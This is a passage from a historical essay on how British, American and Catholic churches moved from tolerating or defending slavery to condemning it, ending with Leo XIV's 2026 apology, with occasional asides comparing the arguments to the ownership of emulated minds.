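The number of petitions grew quickly. By 1788 Parliament had received 103, signed by 60,000 to 100,000 people, according to Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery*. Manchester's alone had 10,639 names, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Campaigning against Slavery*. In 1792 there were 519 petitions, with about 400,000 signatures in total. Of these petitions, 185 came from Scotland, according to It Wisnae Us, a site about Scotland and slavery. Supporters of the trade could not match this.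 *The Breakthrough 1787–92* reports that the largest canvass found from Liverpool, Britain's main slaving port, had 2,320 names.

In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions against slavery, with about 1.3 million signatures. A single women's petition had about 187,000 names. Women had led the sugar boycott but had seldom signed the early petitions.

According to Coffey, about 90 percent of English Methodists signed petitions against slavery in the early 1830s. Most of the original sheets no longer exist, so historians rely on how groups of petitioners described themselves. Signatures given in chapel, in front of the minister and neighbours, also do not reliably show what each person privately thought, but they are good evidence that hardly any Methodist congregation considered disagreement about slavery acceptable.

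### The attacks on missionaries

In August 1823 thousands of slaves rose in Demerara, now part of Guyana, after hearing that the planters were hiding new rights granted by the king. One of their leaders was Quamina, a deacon in the chapel of John Smith, a British missionary. The rebels killed very few white people, but soldiers and courts killed hundreds of slaves. A court martial sentenced Smith to death for encouraging the revolt, and he died in prison before the king's reprieve arrived. In October 1823 a white mob pulled down the Methodist chapel in Barbados.

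Many British chapel-goers now saw slavery as a wrong done to people they felt they knew, as well as to strangers. They had given money to send missionaries like Smith, and had read their letters in church magazines. Baptists, Methodists and Congregationalists also worshipped outside the Church of England, and some of their predecessors had been jailed or had seen their meetinghouses wrecked.

At Christmas 1831 Sam Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher in Jamaica, organised a refusal to work without wages, which grew into a revolt of tens of thousands. The authorities executed more than 300 people, including Sharpe. White colonists blamed the missionaries, arrested several of them and destroyed more than a dozen Baptist and Methodist chapels. William Knibb, one of the arrested Baptist missionaries, sailed to England in 1832. His missionary society had told its agents to stay out of politics,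 but Knibb told its supporters, and then audiences around the country, that the mission could not survive alongside slavery.

Planters had long said that missions would destabilise slavery, and after these revolts they could say they had been right. But by attacking the chapels, they broke the compromise in which missionaries left slavery alone and planters let them preach. Evangelicals of Whitefield's generation had kept quiet about slavery because they put preaching first, and the same priority now turned evangelicals against the owners. Smith's death seems to have moved many congregations more than the deaths of hundreds of slaves. If congregations still react this way, they would probably respond sooner to an attack on their own ministers, or on emulated minds who worshipped with them, than to reports of suffering among emulated minds in general.

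Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. The chapels were partly responsible, but the Jamaican revolt had also shown how hard slavery might become to maintain, and the Reform Act of 1832 had brought in many new members who opposed slavery. The law covered about 800,000 enslaved people, but made most of them keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" until 1838, and paid the owners £20 million.

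### Methodists and Black churches in the United States

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, said in 1852 that the British antislavery movement had never been anti-church because the churches had done their share of the work. American churches, he said, were hostile to abolition. Coffey thinks Douglass exaggerated the contrast to shame his American audience, but American Methodists had opposed slavery at first and then retreated.

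At their founding conference in Baltimore, at Christmas 1784, American Methodists condemned slaveholding and resolved "to extirpate this Abomination from among us". They required members to begin freeing their slaves by legal deed within a year, where the law allowed it. The next spring, Thomas Coke, one of the church's first leaders, preached in Virginia against slavery. A crowd gathered to flog him, and by his account a woman offered them £50 to give him a hundred lashes. The Methodists suspended the rule in June 1785.

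The Quakers had reached their ban only after decades of persuasion, but the Methodists tried to impose a similar rule at once on a young church whose members mostly lived in slave states. As the church grew during the cotton boom of the early nineteenth century, its opposition to slavery faded. Bertram Wyatt-Brown, in *American Abolitionism and Religion*, describes the same decline among Baptists. John Leland, a Baptist preacher who had once called slavery a violent violation of natural rights, later described it as humane and just.

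Methodist preaching still had effects that the church did not control. Richard Allen, born into slavery in 1760, became a Methodist in Delaware. A visiting Methodist preacher convinced Allen's owner that slaveholding was wrong, and the owner let Allen buy his freedom. In Philadelphia, white officials at St George's Methodist church tried to pull Black worshippers up from their knees during prayer because they were in the wrong seats. Allen and others walked out. He opened his own church, Bethel, in 1794, and in 1816 became the first bishop of the African Methodist Episcopal Church, an independent Black denomination.

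Black churches gave their members a place to organise that slaveholders could not vote to close. In 1817 some 3,000 Black Philadelphians met at Bethel Church and rejected the American Colonization Society's plan to send free Black people to Africa. Many white opponents of slavery supported the plan for another decade or more, including Arthur and Lewis Tappan, New York merchants who later funded much of the abolitionist movement.

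### Immediate emancipation and the church splits

In 1824 the English Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick published a pamphlet calling for immediate emancipation. William Lloyd Garrison, who was raised a Baptist, took up the demand in *The Liberator*, the Boston newspaper he founded in 1831. He wanted owners to free their slaves without compensation, and the freed people to stay in the country as citizens.

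This demand suited people who had been through a revival. Charles Grandison Finney, the best-known American revivalist of the time, told sinners to repent immediately. Wyatt-Brown finds that people joined the abolitionists in the same way, by confessing their guilt in having tolerated slavery, repenting, and pledging to treat all people as equal before God. Revivalists expected drunkards to stop drinking at once, and abolitionists likewise expected slaveholders to free the people they enslaved at once rather than over decades. Theodore Dwight Weld, who had worked with Finney, led a team of young speakers who won converts across New York and the Midwest.

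The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, had about 160,000 members at its height later that decade, only about one American in a hundred. Many churchgoers hated the Society. In 1834 rioters in New York vandalised Lewis Tappan's house and attacked a Black church. The Society split in 1840, partly because Garrison, unlike the Tappans, had given up on the churches.

Abolitionists were too few to take over the large denominations, but they made it harder for northern church leaders to ignore slavery. In 1844 the Methodists learned that one of their bishops, James Andrew of Georgia, owned slaves through inheritance and marriage. Their General Conference voted 110 to 68 that he should stop acting as a bishop while he still owned them. Southern Methodists rejected the decision and formed their own church the following year.

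Baptists divided over whether slaveholders could be missionaries. Alabama Baptists asked the national mission board whether it would appoint a slaveholder, and the board replied that it would not appoint anyone who insisted on keeping his slaves. In May 1845 southern Baptists met in Augusta, Georgia, and founded the Southern Baptist Convention. Unlike the Quakers, neither northern majority had tried to expel ordinary slaveholders. But after the splits, southern ministers no longer had to share a denomination with people who called slaveholding a sin.

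## The clergy who defended slavery from the Bible

Southern ministers had been defending slaveholding against the charge that it was a sin for more than twenty years before the Methodists and Baptists split. In 1822 the authorities in Charleston, South Carolina, hanged Denmark Vesey and 34 others for an alleged plot to start a slave revolt. Vesey had worshipped with the city's African Methodists, and many white people concluded that it was dangerous to teach slaves religion. Richard Furman, a leading Baptist minister, wrote to reassure the governor, arguing that religious instruction made slaves safer to live with. Furman University's *Richard Furman's Exposition on Slavery* describes the letter, published in 1823, as both a defence of slavery and a plea to let missions to the slaves continue.

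In *Proslavery* (1987), the historian Larry Tise found that clergy wrote almost half of the defences of slavery published in America. Ministers generally published more than most people, so the figure does not prove that they were keener on slavery than planters or lawyers. Tise also found that many of these clergy had grown up or studied in the North.

### The case from scripture

Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist pastor in Culpeper County, Virginia, set out one of the fullest biblical defenses of slavery in an 1841 essay, which Documenting the American South (2000) reproduces. He bluntly defined slavery as holding a human being without his consent, as property to buy and sell, along with any children, forever. He then asked where God had called this a sin, because he thought Christians needed a "thus saith the Lord" for anything they condemned.

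Stringfellow found many slaveholders in the Bible whom God had favoured. Abraham armed 318 slaves born in his household to rescue his nephew Lot, and his servant listed slaves with gold and camels among the riches God had given him. When Sarah's slave Hagar ran away because Sarah treated her harshly, an angel told Hagar to go back and submit. If God had sent the angel to show how much he hated slavery, Stringfellow wrote, "he took a bad plan to accomplish it". Theodore Clapp, a New Orleans minister quoted in *Slavery and the Constitution*, used the phrase "God dealing in slaves" to describe the same stories.

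The law of Moses was harder to dismiss than the example of the patriarchs, who also lied and married several wives. In Leviticus 25:44–46 God tells the Israelites that they may buy slaves from the nations around them and from foreigners living among them, and leave these slaves to their children as a possession forever. Unlike Israelites who had sold themselves, these slaves did not go free in the jubilee year. Furman relied on these verses in his *Exposition of the Views of the Baptists, Relative to the Coloured Population*. Stringfellow added Exodus 21, under which a master who beats a slave goes unpunished if the slave lives for a day or two, "for he is his money". He thought people who hated such laws would have to hate God for making them.

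Jesus preached in an empire full of slaves and, so far as the Gospels record, never told anyone to free them. Paul told slaves in Ephesus and Colossae to obey their masters. He told the masters to be fair and to stop threatening their slaves, but he did not tell them to free anyone. Peter told slaves to obey even harsh masters. Furman argued that the apostles, who were ready to die for their beliefs, would not have tolerated slaveholders in the church for a moment if slaveholding had been evil.

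Paul also sent Onesimus, traditionally understood to be a runaway slave, back to his owner Philemon, and defenders of slavery used this to justify returning fugitives. Abolitionists also cited Paul's letter to Philemon, because in it he asks Philemon to take Onesimus back as "a brother beloved" and more than a servant. Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian missionary to slaves in Georgia, once preached on the letter to condemn running away. By his own account, half the congregation left, and some of those who stayed insisted there was no such letter in the Bible.

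Quakers had quoted the Golden Rule against slavery from the start, so slavery's defenders had to answer it. Furman replied that wanting something does not make it right. A debtor would like his creditors to forgive his debts, but this doesn't oblige him to forgive everybody who owes him money. Furman concluded that a master owed a slave only what he could reasonably want for himself if he were a slave and had to remain one. This argument assumes that slavery is just, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Stringfellow gave a better reply, that the Golden Rule means the same as "love thy neighbour as thyself", which comes from Leviticus 19, six chapters before God permits the Israelites to buy slaves. He thought Christians should not claim that the two conflict if God saw no conflict between them.

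Stringfellow sent his essay to a prominent abolitionist in New York, who replied with a list of verses against slavery, and Stringfellow published his answers. He agreed that God had made all nations "of one blood", but said this included the foreigners whom the Israelites bought. He said the law against returning a runaway protected only slaves who had fled to Israel from heathen masters. He answered the verse punishing man-stealing with death by noting that Virginia also had a law against stealing people, and nobody thought it made slavery illegal there. This answer assumes that the verse forbids only stealing slaves from their owners. It doesn't address Wesley's complaint that planters' slaves, or their parents, had been free until somebody kidnapped them in Africa.

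If the defenders were right about these passages, anyone who called slavery a sin in itself was accusing God of authorising sin. They could also admit that slavery involved a good deal of cruelty without giving up the argument. They compared it to marriage, in which Paul also told one party to obey, and argued that cruel masters were no more a reason to abolish slavery than cruel husbands were to abolish marriage.

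### The curse on Canaan

Leviticus allows the Israelites to enslave foreigners, whatever their colour. To explain why slaves in America should be African, many preachers cited a story in Genesis 9. Noah got drunk, his son Ham saw him naked, and Noah cursed Ham's son Canaan to be a "servant of servants" to his brothers. Stringfellow took the curse as a decree from God, issued before slavery existed, and counted Africans among the people it covered. Ker, in *Slavery Consistent with Christianity* (1840), claimed that Ham had been born black and his brothers red and white.

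The curse in Genesis 9 does not mention skin colour. Noah cursed Ham's son Canaan, not Ham himself, and the next chapter places Canaan's descendants in and around Palestine. Readers who traced African peoples to Ham usually did so through his other sons, whom Noah did not curse. Stringfellow's own example of the curse being fulfilled was the Gibeonites, whom Joshua made woodcutters and water carriers, and they also lived in Canaan. Abolitionists also pointed out that foretelling something does not make it right. God told Abraham that his descendants would be slaves in a foreign land, and later punished the Egyptians for enslaving them.

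A minister could drop the argument from the curse of Ham and keep everything he had drawn from Leviticus or Paul, but he would lose his biblical reason for enslaving only Black people.

### One blood, and a right to labour

In May 1850 James Henley Thornwell, one of the South's leading Presbyterian theologians, preached at the opening of a church for Black worshippers in Charleston. White Presbyterians had paid for the church and kept control of it, and they had their own seats in the wings, with separate doors. In the sermon, published as *The Rights and the Duties of Masters*, Thornwell said that southerners could have answered the abolitionists quickly by denying that Black people were of the same blood as white people, but that they would have deserved God's curse for it. He said of the slave, "We are not ashamed to call him our brother," and held that slaves had sinned as white people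 had and that Christ had redeemed them equally.

Some scientists, including Josiah Nott, a physician in Alabama, and Louis Agassiz, a Harvard naturalist, argued that the human races had separate origins. This theory could have been very useful to slaveholders, but proslavery ministers generally opposed it. Frederick Ross, a Presbyterian minister in Alabama, called Agassiz's view "semi-infidelity" in *Slavery Ordained of God*. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor and naturalist in Charleston, supported slavery and argued in an 1850 book that all human beings belong to one species. Part of his evidence was that people of mixed ancestry have children as readily as anyone else, whereas mules are usually sterile.

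These ministers had doctrinal reasons to hold that Africans descended from Adam. If they did not, Genesis was wrong, and it was hard to explain how Africans had inherited Adam's sin or why they needed Christ to save them from it. Missions to the slaves would also have made no sense. Furman University quotes its namesake, Richard Furman, as saying that slaves "are also men" and have "immortal souls". Abolitionists therefore could not win these ministers over by proving that slaves had souls, because the ministers already preached that they did.

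The Boston minister William Ellery Channing had argued that slavery by its nature turns a person into a thing. Thornwell replied that this was impossible, since nobody can own another man's conscience. He argued that when Paul told slaves to obey their masters as they would obey Christ, he was speaking to people who could understand a duty, as a tool cannot. Thornwell concluded that the master's right was "not to the man, but to his labour". In his view, a hired man worked because of a contract, and a slave because God's providence had placed him under a master's command. He added that children and apprentices also had to obey, and nobody thought this made them things.

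Stringfellow had insisted that the Bible recognises human beings as property, so the two ministers disagreed about what they were defending. Thornwell's account sounds more humane but describes southern slavery less accurately. A man who bought a woman at auction could take her away from her husband, and he also owned any children she had later. Those children had taken nothing from him that they would have to repay with labour. Parents also have authority over their children, but it is supposed to be for the child's benefit, and it ends when the child grows up.

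Even so, Thornwell's argument is probably the easiest to revive for emulated minds. The company that owns the carpenter's scan could accept everything a church said about her copies' souls, let them attend Sunday services, and claim only their labour. It might add that nobody chooses the circumstances they start life in.

### Fuller and Wayland

In November 1844 the *Christian Reflector*, a Baptist newspaper in Boston, printed a defence of slavery that it had requested from Richard Fuller, a minister in Beaufort, South Carolina. Fuller had inherited several hundred slaves. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University in Rhode Island, answered him in eight letters, and Fuller replied in six. They addressed each other as "My Dear Brother" throughout and published the exchange as a book in 1845. *Francis Wayland and Richard Fuller* (Finn 2013) describes both men as moderates within their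 own camps. Wayland had once banned his students from discussing slavery in class because he thought it would only cause quarrels.

Fuller and Wayland first argued over what slavery was. Fuller defined it as an obligation to work for a master without having agreed to it. He considered cruelty an abuse that the Bible condemned, and he wanted laws against it. Wayland objected that a right to somebody's labour for life must include a right to whatever is needed to enforce it. If slaves who can read are harder to keep, for example, the master may stop them from learning. On this view, Fuller's modest definition would justify the harshest laws in the South. Fuller answered that his definition already covered any rights "necessarily and properly implied". Grosvenor, in *A Review of the "Correspondence" of Messrs. Fuller & Wayland* (1847), took this answer as an admission that Fuller was defending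 the whole southern system, including its bans on education and its police at prayer meetings.

Fuller's main argument was that what God had sanctioned in the Old Testament and permitted in the New could not be a sin. Wayland granted that God had permitted slavery to the Israelites, but said that nobody else could claim that permission, any more than a modern army could claim Joshua's orders to destroy the Canaanites.

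The New Testament was different, because Christians believed it was addressed to everyone. *Uniting a Broken Nation* (Coelho, 2012) closely follows Wayland's sixth letter, which examined the passages about slaves and masters. These passages taught slaves the patience and honesty that Christians owe to everybody and told masters to treat slaves justly, but none of them said that the master had a right to the slave in the first place. Wayland asked his southern readers to imagine that a foreign army had landed and enslaved the people of South Carolina. As Christians, the captives would still have a duty not to lie or steal, but nobody would think this made the conquest legitimate.

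Wayland also pointed out how much Fuller's reading would permit. Roman masters could kill their slaves, and traders on the island of Delos sometimes sold 10,000 people in a day. If the apostles had approved of slavery, they had done so knowing all this, and for every race. In that case, he wrote, the New Testament fell "infinitely below the Declaration of American Independence".

Wayland then had to explain why the apostles had never simply forbidden slavery. He thought God had taught people gradually, as they became able to learn, and had given them principles that would end slavery once people understood them. A father might likewise allow a nearly grown child to do something while teaching principles that ruled it out, and hope that the child would follow them. Fuller indignantly rejected the idea that God would hold back the truth because it was inconvenient. The apostles had attacked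 idolatry, which was at least as well established as slavery, and had suffered for it.

Grosvenor, a Baptist abolitionist, thought that Wayland had lost the debate to Fuller by admitting that God had ever allowed slavery, which was all Fuller needed for his argument. Grosvenor even preferred Fuller's position on one point. Fuller said that if slavery was a sin, owners must give it up at once, whatever the consequences, as the abolitionists themselves taught. Wayland called slavery wrong but wanted it to end gradually.

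Wayland seems to have had the stronger argument about Paul. His imaginary invasion shows that someone can tell people how to behave under a power without endorsing it. But it doesn't help with Leviticus, where God directly gives the buyers permission. To explain that passage, Wayland needed his theory of gradual teaching, which worried people who wondered what other commands a clever reader might decide humanity had outgrown.

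### Reading for the letter or the spirit

The historian Mark Noll calls this correspondence one of the last serious one-on-one debates about slavery in the United States, in a passage that Roberts quotes in *Scripture in the Public Forum*. In *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006), Noll argues that the way most American Protestants read the Bible favoured slavery's defenders. These Protestants believed that an ordinary person could take the Bible's words in their plain sense and know what God required. A defender of slavery therefore only had to quote Leviticus 25, while his opponent had to explain why the passage did not settle the matter.

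Some opponents of slavery appealed to the spirit of the Bible as a whole. Albert Barnes, a Presbyterian minister in Philadelphia, wrote in *The Church and Slavery* that Christianity was opposed to slavery "in its whole spirit and tendency". To many readers this sounded like a polite way of disagreeing with scripture. Thornwell told his Charleston audience that such critics had already conceded that the Bible's literal text supported the South. In Noll's account, William Lloyd Garrison further weakened their case because he seemed ready to reject the Bible if it supported slavery.

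Other opponents accepted the Bible's literal words but denied that they described anything like American slavery. Under the law of Moses, a slave whose master knocked out his tooth went free (Exodus 21:27), and no southern state had such a rule. This argument was probably stronger, but it took more patience to follow, since it required comparing many passages and knowing some ancient history. It also raised the question of race. John Fee, an abolitionist minister in Kentucky, pointed out that many slaves in the Roman world were white, so the defenders' reading would also justify enslaving white Americans, which few white southerners wanted to do. Noll thinks most white Americans, North and South, took Black inferiority for granted and so never noticed that this belief had not come from the Bible.

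But literal reading can't be the whole explanation. Noll found that conservative Protestants in other countries, who trusted the Bible just as much but did not live among slaveholders, were mostly unpersuaded by the American defence of slavery.

Clergy who read the Bible this way would have less scriptural evidence to cite about emulated minds. Furman's argument from silence relied on the fact that the apostles knew slavery well and chose not to forbid it, whereas no biblical writer knew of emulated minds. Both sides would probably have to argue from general principles, as Barnes did, unless a church first decided that owning an emulated mind was slavery in the biblical sense. In that case the owners could quote Leviticus, though hardly any Christian body would now accept it as a defence.

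In June 1995, 150 years after its founding, the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution in Atlanta admitting that many of its forebears had defended the right to own slaves. It repudiated slavery as a historic evil and apologised to African Americans for condoning racism. The resolution cited Acts 17:26, the "one blood" verse, which Stringfellow had always said he believed, but did not mention Leviticus 25.

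## Catholic teaching on slavery from permission to apology

In May 2026, almost 31 years after the Southern Baptists apologised, Pope Leo XIV asked for pardon on behalf of the Catholic Church for its part in slavery. Unlike the Baptists, who had nobody to settle for all of them what Leviticus allowed, Catholics had the *magisterium*, the Church's official teaching authority, which the pope and bishops exercise. From the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, popes used this authority to condemn particular kinds of enslavement while still letting Catholics own slaves.

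### The Canary Islands and West Africa

In the early fifteenth century, Spanish and Portuguese raiders captured people from the Canary Islands, some of whom had already become Christians. Pope Eugene IV objected in January 1435 in *Sicut dudum*, a bull, or formal papal decree. In the translation on the Catholic website Fish Eaters, he orders owners to free every captive islander within fifteen days, without taking any money, or be excommunicated, which would bar them from the sacraments. The closing part extends this penalty to future raiders, but only if they enslave islanders who have been baptized or are seeking baptism, so the bull gave little protection from later raids to islanders who did not want to become Christians.

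Nicholas V gave Portugal much more freedom. In *Dum diversas* (1452), quoted in the Searchable Museum's *Colonization, Captivity, and Catholic Authority*, he allowed the Portuguese king to conquer Muslims, pagans and other "enemies of Christ" and reduce them to perpetual servitude. He repeated the grant in *Romanus pontifex* in 1455, when Portuguese ships were already bringing captives from the West African coast.

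The Portuguese could not have conquered that coast, whose inhabitants soon killed one of the first raiders and most of his crew. They mostly bought slaves from African sellers instead. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Pope Nicolas V and the Portuguese Slave Trade*, the bull of 1455 in effect authorised this trade too. The bull also gave Africans a reason to convert, because a Christian ruler could negotiate with Portugal as an equal. In the 1520s the Christian king of Kongo used his religious standing to try to limit the Portuguese slave trade from his country.

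### Just and unjust titles

Eugene and Nicholas could both claim to be applying the same rule. In law, a *title* is the ground on which somebody owns a thing, and Catholic theologians held that a master could have a just title to a slave. They generally recognised four just titles, which came largely from Roman law. A person could become a slave through capture in a just war, as punishment for a serious crime, by selling himself, or by being born to an enslaved mother. If raiders had kidnapped him, the title was unjust, and whoever held him owed him his freedom. Blackstone rejected three of the four just titles in the argument that Wesley borrowed in 1774.

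Under this rule, a Catholic had to ask only how a particular person had come to be owned, not whether anyone may own a person. A buyer in Lisbon or Havana could seldom find out, because the war, if there had been one, had taken place far away and the seller had good reason to call it just. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit who taught in Portugal in the late sixteenth century, questioned traders and found that they did not ask how the people they bought had been enslaved. He thought most of the trade was sinful, but he still accepted slavery itself.

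The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *Leo XIV contra new Babel*, reads *Dum diversas* as a case of just title, in which Nicholas allowed servitude as punishment for enemies defeated in a just war. The bull's wording is much broader, covering pagans wherever they live, and most of the people Portuguese traders bought had never fought Portugal.

A church that reasoned this way about emulated minds could condemn the theft of a brain scan and still accept the sale of copies if the person scanned had signed a consent form. The company that owned the carpenter's scan would cite her signature. If it later made new copies from the first two, it might claim to own those too, as masters claimed the children of enslaved mothers.

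### The Indies and the debate at Valladolid

In the 1530s priests in Spain's American colonies complained to Rome that settlers were enslaving Indians and excusing it by calling them subhuman. Paul III answered in June 1537 with *Sublimis Deus*, which blamed the devil for that opinion. He reasoned that God had made human beings for eternal life, which they could reach only through faith in Christ, so anyone with a human nature must be able to receive the faith. The Indians were "true men", and he had heard that they were eager to become Christians. He therefore declared that they kept their liberty and property even outside the Church, and that any enslavement of them was void.

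Paul extended the ruling to all other nations that Christians might later discover. Catholics who wanted to protect emulated minds could quote this passage, since it covered people he knew nothing about. But he made the rule for beings with a human nature, so these Catholics would first have to show that a copy of a human brain has a human nature.

The Spanish government resented the interference. John-Charles Duffy, who translated the bull with Benjamin Phillips, explains that Paul gave in to pressure and withdrew a related decree that excommunicated anyone who enslaved Indians. It is unclear whether he also revoked the bull, but the bull had little force without the penalty. In 1548 Paul confirmed that people in Rome could buy and sell slaves. He may have seen no contradiction, because many slaves in Italy were Muslims captured at sea in what Catholics considered a just war.

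In 1550 Charles V, the king of Spain, stopped new conquests in the Americas and asked a panel of theologians and lawyers at Valladolid whether he could justly make war on Indians before anyone had preached to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle, argued that he could. Sepúlveda thought the Indians were what Aristotle had called slaves by nature, people who reason too poorly to govern themselves and are better off under a master. He added that war would punish their idolatry, save the victims of human sacrifice and make the missionaries' work easier.

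Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former slaveholder who had become a bishop in Mexico, read his reply aloud for five days. He argued that natural slaves, if there were any, must be as rare as other freaks of nature, and that God would not have filled a continent with them. He pointed out that the Indians had cities, laws and skilled crafts. He even defended human sacrifice as the mistake of people who sincerely wanted to give God the best they had. The judges never issued a joint verdict.

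Both men believed that Indians had souls, although popular accounts often describe this as a debate over that question. Sepúlveda wanted Indians conquered partly so that priests could save their souls.

Las Casas had also suggested sending African slaves to the colonies to spare the Indians. He later learned how the Portuguese captured Africans, decided that enslaving them was as unjust as enslaving Indians, and wrote that he was not sure God would excuse his ignorance.

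### Two friars in Havana and an Angolan in Rome

Francisco José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans went further than Las Casas. Both were friars of the Capuchin order, a Franciscan branch, and they met in Havana in 1681. They preached that none of the accepted grounds for enslavement applied to the Africans in Cuba, so owners had to free them and pay them for their past work. They refused to absolve slaveholders who would not promise to do this. Each wrote a treatise against the enslavement of Africans while still in Havana. The local church authorities excommunicated and imprisoned them, and eventually shipped them to Spain.

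In 1684 Lourenço da Silva Mendonça took a similar complaint to Pope Innocent XI in Rome. He belonged to the royal family of Ndongo, in what is now Angola, had lived in Brazil, Portugal and Spain, and represented lay brotherhoods of Black Catholics. His petition objected to the torture of slaves and to perpetual slavery, which bound even baptised Africans and their children. The Vatican department in charge of missions was shocked enough to write to the pope's ambassadors in Madrid and Lisbon.

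The Capuchins in Rome then asked the Holy Office, which judged questions of doctrine, to condemn a list of statements about the slave trade. It did so in March 1686, ruling that nobody could use force or fraud to capture Africans who had harmed no one, or buy people captured this way. Anyone who already held such captives had to free and compensate them.

The ruling came 88 years before Wesley told planters that buying stolen people was as bad as stealing them, and it had the authority of Rome behind it. Yet it changed almost nothing. It still allowed owners to hold slaves under a just title, and an owner could always suppose that he had one. Rome also had no equivalent of the Quakers' visiting committees. The kings of Spain and Portugal, who chose the bishops in their colonies and profited from slavery, did not enforce the ruling.

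### The Jesuit sale and the letter of 1839

In 1838 Thomas Mulledy, the head of the Jesuits in Maryland, sold 272 enslaved people to two Louisiana planters for $115,000. Jan Roothaan, the superior of the whole order, had approved the sale from Rome on the condition that the Jesuits keep families together, make sure the enslaved people could practise their religion, and not spend the money on debts. Mulledy used part of the first payment for Georgetown College's debts, some families were separated, and many of the people sold ended up far from any Catholic church. Roothaan made Mulledy resign for breaking the conditions, but Mulledy became president of Georgetown again in 1845.

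Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade the next year, partly because the British government had asked him to. In the English text of *In Supremo Apostolatus*, he forbids Catholics to reduce anyone to servitude or take part in the "inhuman traffic" in Black people. He also forbids clergy and laity to defend the traffic or teach that it is permissible. He does not tell slave owners to free their slaves.

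The wording still allowed the old distinction between just and unjust titles to slaves. In a translation quoted by Aleteia (2022), a Catholic news site, Gregory warns Christians not to "bother unjustly" Indians, Black people and others, but the text above omits "unjustly". Gregory also complained that traders bought and sold Africans "without any distinction", however they had become slaves. The Latin, which doc.surf's *In supremo apostolatus* prints beside two translations, could mean that such sales are always wrong or that the traders' fault was failing to separate just titles from unjust ones.

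During the election campaign of 1840, John Forsyth, the American secretary of state and a slaveholder from Georgia, suggested that the pope had sided with the abolitionists. John England, the Catholic bishop of Charleston, replied in a series of public letters that Pope Gregory XVI had condemned only the trade that brought new slaves from Africa, not slavery within the United States. England wrote that the American bishops had read the pope's letter together at a council in Baltimore, and that none of them thought it applied to slaveholding at home. He also reported that Gregory had told him in person that the southern states had inherited slavery and were not involved in the slave trade.

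Bishop England was right that Pope Gregory had not ordered anyone to free slaves. His reading is less convincing about sales, because Gregory had condemned buying and selling people who were already slaves, and dealers did this openly in England's own city. But Catholics were an unpopular minority in the South, and England had good reason to fear for them if their neighbours took them for abolitionists. He said that he disliked slavery but could not see how to end it.

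Other Catholic leaders expressed no dislike of slavery. The historian John McGreevy, writing in Commonweal, quotes John Hughes, the archbishop of New York, who saw no real difference between an owner's relation to his slaves and a parent's to his children. McGreevy thinks the Catholics most loyal to Rome rarely became abolitionists, partly because they detected anti-Catholic feeling in the movement.

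### The Holy Office in 1866

The year after the United States abolished slavery, the Holy Office ruled that slavery "considered in itself" was not contrary to natural or divine law. It was answering Guglielmo Massaia, a missionary bishop among the Oromo people of Ethiopia, who had asked whether Christians there could buy and sell slaves, accept them as payment for debts and witness contracts about them.

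The *Instruction of the Holy Office* defines owning a slave as having a perpetual right to use his labour for one's own benefit. Thornwell had claimed almost the same right for American slaveholders in 1850. The Holy Office concluded from this definition that Christians could sell, buy, exchange or give away slaves under certain conditions. A buyer had to be morally certain that nobody had stolen the slave from a lawful owner or enslaved him unjustly. A seller could not ignore a slave's marriage or hand him over to someone likely to treat him inhumanely or endanger his faith. The law in the American South had never given slaves such protections.

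The instruction makes an exception for people enslaved unjustly. They still have a right to be free, so a Christian may not buy them against their will. But if they learn of this right, cannot escape, and ask a Christian to buy them from a harsher master, he may pay a fair price and keep them as slaves.

An emulated mind could likewise beg a Catholic hospital to buy it from an owner who planned to delete it. The reasoning of 1866 would allow the hospital to buy the mind and keep it at work. Most Catholics today would probably expect the hospital to free it.

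### Condemnation without exceptions

Twenty-two years after this instruction, Leo XIII taught that slavery was contrary to what God and nature had originally intended and had come into the world through sin. He taught this in a letter to the bishops of Brazil, *In Plurimis*, dated 5 May 1888. Brazilians had been freeing slaves in honour of his fiftieth anniversary as a priest. Eight days after the letter, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

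The Catholic Church condemned slavery outright when hardly any Catholics still owned slaves. Quaker leaders had also given up most of their slaves before they banned slaveholding, but many of their members and most of their neighbours still depended on it then.

Leo XIII did not present this as a new teaching. He claimed that the Church had been working patiently towards abolition for eighteen centuries, which McGreevy calls "a theological sleight of hand". In *Catholicae Ecclesiae* (1890), he named twelve popes who, he said, had made every effort to eliminate slavery wherever it existed. The list included Paul III, who had confirmed the right to buy slaves in Rome, but omitted Nicholas V.

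In 1965 the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* listed slavery with murder, torture and the selling of women and children among the offences against human dignity that it called infamies. In section 27, which contains the list, the Council first asks everyone to consider each neighbour "without exception as another self". The bishops cited no earlier teaching on slavery and did not discuss whether anyone could hold a just title to a slave. In 1993 John Paul II used the same list to illustrate acts that are evil in themselves, whatever the circumstances. If slavery is evil in itself, no war, crime or contract can give anyone such a title.

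### The apology of 2026

Leo XIV (2026) returned to this history in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical mainly about artificial intelligence. An encyclical is a pope's teaching letter, usually to the whole Church. In section 174, which Renovaré's *Safeguarding Humanity* quotes in part, Leo warns that if nobody thinks about the ethics of digital systems, they could lead to new atrocities as shameful as those of the past. In section 175, he calls human trafficking a contemporary form of slavery and says that people who tolerate it become complicit in some way.

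*The apology and thank you in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (Hattrup, 2026) prints the full text of the apology, which is in section 176. Leo XIV writes that people today cannot judge the past as though later moral standards had always been available, but also cannot deny how slow society and the Church were to denounce slavery. He acknowledges that Church institutions owned slaves and that the Holy See, at the request of rulers, several times regulated and legitimised "forms of subjugation", sometimes including the enslavement of "infidels". A formal, absolute and universal condemnation came only in the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII. He writes that the Church had always affirmed the dignity of every human being, "even if it took eighteen centuries" to recognise explicitly that slavery was fully incompatible with it. He calls this a wound in Christian memory and asks for pardon "in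 the name of the Church".

The pope's footnotes cite the bulls of 1435, 1452 and 1455, a fourth bull from the same period, and the instruction of 1866. The Irish Examiner's *Pope makes historic apology for Holy See’s own role in legitimising slavery* reports that in section 177 he urges the Church to condemn trafficking that uses digital technology, so that it will not have to ask for pardon again.

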